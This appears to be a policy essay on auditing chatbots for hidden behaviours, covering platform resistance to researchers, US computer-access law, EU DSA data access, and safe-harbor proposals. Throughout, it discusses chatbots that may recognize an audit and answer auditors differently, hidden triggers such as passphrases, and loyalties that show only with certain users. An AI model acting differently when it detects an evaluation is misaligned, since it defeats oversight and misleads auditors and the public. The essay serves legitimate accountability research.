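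The emissions researchers got around Volkswagen's software by measuring emissions during ordinary driving. For a chatbot, the closest equivalent is chat histories donated by users from before the audit began, since neither the questions nor the accounts came from an auditor. The next best option is replaying real messages. GPT-5.2 mistook OpenAI's replays for tests about as rarely as it mistook real conversations for tests. If a behavior appears in donated histories but not when the auditor sends similar questions, a plausible explanation is that the chatbot recognized the audit. The auditor could then resend the donors' exact messages through new accounts to see whether the wording of the audit questions made the difference.

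## How companies have blocked audits and how auditors responded

A company that recognizes an auditor can serve misleading answers, but it can also close the auditor's accounts, threaten to sue, or shut down the tool that supplied the data. The last three reactions are much better documented than deception, probably because auditors notice them.

### Account bans

The Ad Observatory, a project at New York University, studied political advertising on Facebook. Volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the ads they saw and Facebook's explanation of why it had shown them each one. Facebook's public ad library left out much of this targeting information. Facebook demanded in October 2020 that the project end, but the researchers continued. On August 3, 2021, the company disabled the accounts of Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and others on the team.

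The extension ran in the volunteers' browsers, so the ban did not stop it. But the team lost access to Facebook's ad library and to CrowdTangle, Facebook's tool for tracking public posts, which the team had been using to study vaccine misinformation.

Facebook said that the extension endangered users' privacy and that a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required the company to act. Two days later, an official at the commission wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research. The researchers could also answer the privacy objection because outsiders could inspect the extension's code. Mozilla had reviewed the code and found that the extension did not collect information about volunteers' friends.

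When an audit runs through volunteers' chatbot accounts, a company that objects could suspend the volunteers as well as the researchers. In the Princeton audit of ChatGPT, for example, the extension sent questions from participants' own accounts. Someone who loses a ChatGPT account may lose years of conversations, so auditors should warn volunteers and have them export their histories first.

Bans can also bias the results of an audit that continues despite them. Suppose an auditor opens 100 accounts that mention a candidate trigger and 100 that don't, and the company bans 30 of the first group and 5 of the second. The behavior then appears in 14 of the 70 remaining trigger accounts (20%) and in 5 of the 95 remaining controls (5%). Depending on what the banned accounts would have shown, the rate across all 100 accounts could be anywhere from 14% to 44% for the trigger group and from 5% to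 10% for the controls. The lowest possible trigger rate is above the highest possible control rate, so the bans alone cannot explain the difference. If the company had banned ten more controls, the control rate could have been as high as 20%, and the bans could have explained it.

### Legal threats

In March 2020, the Berlin nonprofit AlgorithmWatch began studying Instagram, which Facebook owned. About 1,500 volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded their feeds. The first results suggested that Instagram gave more prominence to pictures of people showing bare skin.

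In May 2021, Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that the project broke Instagram's terms and European data-protection law, because volunteers' feeds included posts by people who had not agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch replied that it had collected only what volunteers could see. According to AlgorithmWatch, Facebook said it would move to "more formal engagement" unless they resolved the matter. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat to sue, which Facebook denied making. AlgorithmWatch could not afford a court case, so it ended the project in July and deleted the data it held.

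Facebook never had to show that its legal objections were right. A company can stop a small organization's audit with a letter or a meeting, with almost no downside for itself. The Ad Observatory, which had a university's support, continued after a similar demand.

AlgorithmWatch made the dispute public and campaigned for a legal right to platform data, which the European Union later created. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that the nonprofit has obtained access under that right, as a vetted researcher, to study whether Google's AI-written search summaries take readers away from news sites.

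### Lawsuits

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, scraped posts from X and published reports on hate speech there. X sued the group in July 2023, alleging that it had run a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers, according to Kolodny's CNBC article *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*. X sought damages for the lost advertising, which it put at tens of millions of dollars.

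A federal judge in California dismissed X's case against CCDH on March 25, 2024. In the *Order (granting CCDH's Motion to Dismiss)*, posted by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the judge wrote that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X had sued for breach of its terms of service rather than defamation, so it did not have to prove that the reports were false. According to the Knight Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*, the institute and three civil-liberties groups had argued in a brief that a company should not be able to use a contract claim to recover damages for reputational harm caused by criticism.

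X appealed, and the case still seems undecided. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that the judges appeared skeptical at the hearing. One questioned X's claim for contract damages, and another doubted that nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information.

Even if CCDH wins again, that won't make scraping permissible under X's terms. The dispute is largely about which losses X can recover from a researcher who breaks them. Since November 2024, the terms have also set damages of $15,000 per million posts for anyone who violates them by collecting more than a million posts a day. Most audits collect far fewer. The simulated accounts in the audit of X together recorded fewer than 10,000 posts a day.

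A second lawsuit concerns a method closer to a simulated account. Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog, reported in November 2023 that X had placed big companies' ads next to pro-Nazi posts. X alleged in its complaint that Media Matters had set up an account to follow only extremists and large brands, then refreshed the feed until such pairs appeared, and that hardly any real users had seen them. X also sued for defamation in Ireland. An American appeals court lifted an order blocking the Irish case, because Media Matters had waited too long to object (Varona, 2025, *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*).

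An auditor looking for a hidden trigger also has to test unusual accounts, because they may be the only ones that set off the behavior. A positive result shows that the behavior exists for such an account, but not how many people it affects. Auditors can protect themselves and better inform readers by publishing the account's full history, the number of attempts and an estimate of how many real users resemble it.

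### Closed data tools

A company can also end an audit without mentioning the auditor, by shutting down the tool the audit depends on. Researchers and journalists used CrowdTangle to see which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Meta, Facebook's parent company, shut it down in August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. Academics and some nonprofits can apply to use its replacement, the Meta Content Library, but most news organizations are excluded. Researchers generally have to analyze the data inside a controlled environment instead of downloading it.

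X, then called Twitter, announced in February 2023 that it would end free access to its API. The cheapest plan for large organizations reportedly cost $42,000 a month. That November, Reuters reported on a survey by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research in which researchers described more than 100 projects they had canceled, suspended or changed because of X's policies.

Some auditors moved to other platforms and others narrowed their questions. Data donation and simulated accounts, which record what a feed shows without using the API, became more important. Neither replaces a tool that can search all public posts. An auditor with a few hundred accounts can compare what X shows to different users but cannot tell how often a post appeared across the platform.

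Chatbots never had an equivalent tool, because their answers are private. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that leading models, unlike search engines, also require an account. This gives AI developers more control over who studies them than social media companies had, although some have since opened a limited version of their chatbots to people who are not logged in.

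### What US law forbids

The main American law on unauthorized computer use is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), first passed in the 1980s. It criminalizes obtaining information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. For years, auditors feared that the law covered breaking a website's terms of service, for example by opening an account under a false name.

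Christian Sandvig, lead author of *Auditing Algorithms*, challenged the law in 2016 with other researchers and a journalism organization. By the end, the only remaining plaintiffs were Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, who had also worked on the 2013 study of personalization in Google's results. They planned to create fictitious job seekers and jobs on sites such as LinkedIn and Monster to test whether race or gender changed how the sites ranked candidates. Each profile would state that the person or job was not real.

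The US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) that this plan would not be a crime. It held that someone accesses a computer without authorization only by getting past an "authentication gate", for example with someone else's password. Wilson and Mislove would instead log in with passwords they had received for their own test accounts. The judge read the law narrowly because terms of service are long, change often and give people poor notice of what is criminal, and because treating a breach as a crime would let each website write its own criminal law.

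*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* overstates this ruling in its note on legality, which says that a 2018 decision "allowed researchers to violate platforms' terms of service for research purposes". That decision only let one of the plaintiffs' claims proceed. The note links to the 2020 opinion, which found that the planned violations were not crimes under one federal law. It gave researchers no special permission, and the court dismissed the case as moot without deciding whether the First Amendment protects such research. The judge also wrote that breaking a site's terms may have consequences under other federal and state laws. The X audit's team sensibly also consulted a law clinic.

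The ruling also does not bind courts outside the District of Columbia (ZwillGen, *DC Court Ruling Reduces Webscraping Risk*, 2020).

The Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) applies nationwide. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a license-plate database for money. The court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database, even if not for that purpose. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down. An analysis in Lawfare concludes that after this ruling, violating terms of service is not a crime under the CFAA. But in a footnote, the court declined to decide whether only technical barriers can close the gate, or whether contracts and policies can too.

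This leaves some uncertainty about cease-and-desist letters like the one Facebook sent to the Ad Observatory. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* considers it unsettled whether such a letter can withdraw authorization, but expects courts to read the law narrowly. *Do We Even Need the Computer Fraud & Abuse Act (CFAA)?* (2021), on Eric Goldman's blog, expects courts to continue to let letters withdraw authorization. The post calls this backwards, since a one-sided demand would then have more legal force than a contract both sides had accepted.

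| What the auditor does | Crime under the CFAA? | Could the company sue for breach of contract? |
|---|---|---|
| Opens a test account with invented details, where anyone can sign up | No, according to *Sandvig* | Yes |
| Continues after a cease-and-desist letter | Unsettled | Yes |
| Uses false or borrowed business documents to pass a check | *Sandvig* left this open | Yes |
| Logs in with a password that belongs to someone else, without permission | Probably | Yes |

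The hiQ Labs case illustrates the last column. hiQ scraped public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might quit. In 2019 and again in 2022, an appeals court found that this probably did not violate the CFAA. Later in 2022, a lower court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by having contractors open fake accounts. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ. The fake accounts broke the same kind of term that a simulated-account audit breaks, though a court might award much less against a university that caused no measurable loss than against a business like hiQ.

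### The right to data under Article 40

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Article 40(12) requires the company to give researchers access, without undue delay, to data that anyone can already see on the service, such as public posts and their share counts. Researchers can belong to nonprofits as well as universities. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and use it only to study *systemic risks*. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, fundamental rights, elections or mental well-being.

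Article 40(4) covers data that the public cannot see. A researcher has to belong to a research organization and apply to the Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator in the country where the company has its EU base. If the regulator finds the request necessary and proportionate, it orders the company to comply. The company can ask for changes if it does not have the data, or if disclosure would seriously endanger security or trade secrets.

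Researchers could make little use of this second route until the Commission adopted detailed rules, known as a delegated act, in July 2025. The rules took effect on October 29. They set out how to apply and give examples of data that researchers can request, most of which an auditor could never observe from outside. The examples include what individual users saw, the data used to personalize recommendations and the results of A/B tests, in which a company gives different versions of a feature to different users.

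The right is useful only if regulators enforce it. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act, partly for restricting researchers' access to data. It found that X's terms prohibited eligible researchers from scraping public data and that X's application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way. X had 90 working days to submit a plan for fixing the access problems.

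X appealed to the EU's General Court, and the dispute became part of a wider conflict with the United States. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) reports that the US government was preparing a trade investigation and had barred people involved in European technology regulation from entry, including Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner. Imran Ahmed, the head of CCDH and a lawful US resident, was on the same list, and he went to court to prevent his deportation. A researcher who has won against a platform may still face pressure from a government.

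Enforcement is also slow. According to Verfassungsblog, investigations typically take 18 to 24 months. By then the company may have replaced the chatbot's model several times, so a decision about access would come too late to study the behavior that prompted the request. The auditor should ask the company early to preserve the relevant logs.

### AI companies' terms and account checks

AI companies can resist audits in most of the same ways as platforms. OpenAI's consumer terms prohibit users from extracting ChatGPT's output with software, and Anthropic's prohibit automated access to Claude except through the API or with permission. An auditor who pays for the API can send as many automated queries as the rate limits allow. Sending the same queries through the chat interface violates the terms, even though some triggers exist only there.

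Large sets of similar queries may also look like an attempt to copy a model through *distillation*, which means training another model on its answers. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies have begun sharing information to detect distillation that violates their terms. The article does not mention auditors, but if 1,000 users sent the same prompt with one fact changed, as in a paired comparison, a company could easily mistake the audit for an attempt to collect training data.

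Identity checks make it harder to open many accounts. Since 2025, OpenAI has required organizations to verify themselves with a government-issued ID before they can use some of its most advanced models through the API. One ID can verify only one organization every 90 days. An auditor who wanted ten independent organizations would need to find ten people willing to submit their IDs, or spend more than two years verifying them all with one person's ID.

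*Sandvig* may not protect an auditor who gets around such a check. Wilson had once used a real business's information to register on a job site, and the judge declined to decide whether that would be a crime. The opinion protects the use of invented details on sites where anyone can sign up, but it does not extend that protection to passing as a real person whose identity the company has checked. Using real volunteers who verify their own identities is safer, but it means smaller samples.

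Account bans have already affected AI research. Longpre and colleagues know of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney suspended during public-interest work, though they withhold most details to protect the people involved. In the case they describe, an artist found that the image generator Midjourney reproduced copyrighted material. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's accounts without warning or explanation. The artist lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions and had trouble opening new accounts because the company had blocked credit cards and email addresses.

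The suspensions matter mainly because they deter other researchers. Drawing on their own experience and conversations with colleagues, Longpre and 22 coauthors report that some researchers wait to see what happens to the first person who tries something, choose harmless topics over serious ones, or share results only with friends. They acknowledge that their sample is skewed because it leaves out anyone who had already given up on such work. A model's most serious hidden behaviors are likely to involve the topics that cautious researchers avoid. Lamerton and Roger's models, for example, showed their loyalty only when users wanted to take drastic or violent action.

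Researchers often use models with downloadable weights because nobody can cut off their access to a copy on their own computer. But this doesn't help them find behaviors specific to a company's product.

AI companies can also use computer-access law. When The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the case, arguing that the newspaper had in effect hacked ChatGPT to get it to reproduce articles. Another American law, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, forbids bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works. Researchers asked for an exemption to study bias in AI models, but the Copyright Office recommended against it in 2024, mainly because it thought most of the obstacles they described, such as account suspensions, did not come from section 1201.

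### The safe-harbor proposal

Security researchers have faced similar threats for decades, and many companies now promise not to sue people who report flaws responsibly. Such a promise is called a *safe harbor*. Longpre and colleagues proposed extending it to research on any behavior of an AI system, including output that the company's rules normally prohibit. They asked for two commitments:

- Under a *legal safe harbor*, the company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. It also waives any terms that would forbid the research.
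- Under a *technical safe harbor*, the company tries not to suspend researchers' accounts, and provides an independent appeal and reinstatement if it does so by mistake.

In return, researchers would protect users' privacy, avoid damaging the system and report flaws promptly. They would usually wait up to 90 days before publishing details that could cause harm. Someone outside the company would judge whether researchers had acted in good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision for themselves, so their safe harbors offered little certainty. A company's promise also doesn't change criminal law. Longpre and colleagues suggest that governments issue their own policies, as the US Department of Justice did in 2022 when it said that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research.

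Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that none of the seven developers the group reviewed offered comprehensive protection. Most of their safe harbors covered only traditional security problems, such as break-ins to other people's accounts. Only three of the companies appeared to have a way to appeal a suspension.

OpenAI was the first to respond. After reading an early draft of the proposal, it extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues found the scope somewhat unclear. A journalist or nonprofit might not count as academic, and an audit of shopping recommendations might not count as safety research. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programs for many companies, published a standard safe harbor for AI research, but it applies only to companies that adopt it. Neither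 step fulfills both commitments in full, and companies have been slower to protect researchers from account suspensions than from lawsuits.

The technical safe harbor could undermine audits of hidden behavior by letting companies identify the auditors, a drawback the proposal does not discuss. In one suggested version, universities or nonprofits approve researchers, who then use API keys that the company can trace to the approving organization. A company that can recognize these keys to exempt them from bans can also answer their queries differently. Research programs that ask applicants to describe their plans have the same problem, and the descriptions may also reveal the candidate triggers. Protection after the fact works better for these audits. The auditor uses ordinary accounts, documents the study with a university or other third party before it begins, and identifies the accounts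 to the company only if it suspends them.

When auditors must report a flaw to the company first, the company can remove the trigger within days, and others may then be unable to reproduce the finding. Before reporting it, auditors should save the full responses with their dates and have a second team repeat the test.

### ChatGPT becomes a very large search engine

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission brought ChatGPT under the strictest part of the Digital Services Act. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* classifies it as a Very Large Online Search Engine. It is the first chatbot in that category. OpenAI has four months from its notification, until January 2027, to comply with the additional duties. (Some coverage gives an earlier date. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU's DSA* (2026), for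 instance, puts the deadline at the end of November.)

OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks its service creates, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data under Article 40. According to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026), the risk assessments are due every year and before OpenAI launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, will help supervise the company and handle requests from vetted researchers.

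It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that answers prompts and can search the web as it does. The legal category concerns search, and the figure of 159.1 million EU users that Vermeulen and Lemoine cite counts users of the search function. Many conversations involve no search. For example, when someone tells ChatGPT about a depressive episode, the system may move the message to a stricter model without looking anything up.

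Vermeulen and Lemoine see two ways the rules could still cover such conversations. First, the designation does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. Second, OpenAI must also assess risks from systems related to its search engine, and chat without search may be one of them. The Commission's release similarly mentions powers to examine "any related system", but only "where applicable". Neither the Commission nor a court has settled the question. The release does not mention OpenAI's API, so the designation probably does not cover a hidden behavior in another company's product built on an OpenAI model.

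### What researchers could request

The right to public data may be of little use for auditing ChatGPT. Article 40(12) covers millions of public posts on X, but ChatGPT's answers are private unless a user shares a link, so very little of its output is "publicly accessible". Researchers could argue that an answer counts as public if anyone can get it by asking, even without logging in. If regulators accepted that, OpenAI's ban on automated queries would resemble the ban on scraping that contributed to X's fine. This argument has not been tested, and it would not cover memory or account history.

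Vetted access is more promising, because OpenAI has records of how ChatGPT treated real users. The requests below are examples based on the kinds of data the delegated act mentions. OpenAI may not keep all of these records, and could object to some requests by citing trade secrets.

| Candidate trigger | Data to request | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| An emotional message | Counts of switches between models, by topic and age group | What causes a switch, and whom it affects |
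| Political views in memory | Records of which memories ChatGPT used in answers about elections | Whether the shift toward users' own parties has a traceable cause |
| A user's wealth or health | Data used to personalize answers and ads | Which inferred facts the system can act on |
| Membership of a test group | Results of A/B tests | Whether some users got a version with more of the behavior |
| A secret passphrase | Unusual strings that often precede similar answers | Possibly the phrase, if anyone has used it |

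Each request has to concern a systemic risk in the EU. Risks to elections, minors and mental well-being easily qualify. Higher prices for wealthy users could qualify as a consumer protection issue, since the law treats consumer protection as a fundamental right. A request to study insecure code written for organizations in Tibet would be harder to justify.

Access to logs would make rare triggers much easier to search for. Searching for a one-in-a-million trigger would take 11 years at the Stanford study's rate, but ChatGPT probably answers enough messages in Europe within hours for the same search. A regulator is unlikely to hand over millions of private conversations, but it could let researchers run an automated judge on the company's own computers and take away only the counts. There would still be false alarms, and someone would still need permission to read the flagged answers.

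Like donated chat histories, a company's logs contain answers the model gave to users rather than to an auditor. But the company chooses and prepares the records afterwards, so it could leave some out. Researchers can check a sample against chat histories that users have downloaded themselves. If a user's download contains conversations missing from the company's data for the same period, the auditor has independent evidence of a gap.
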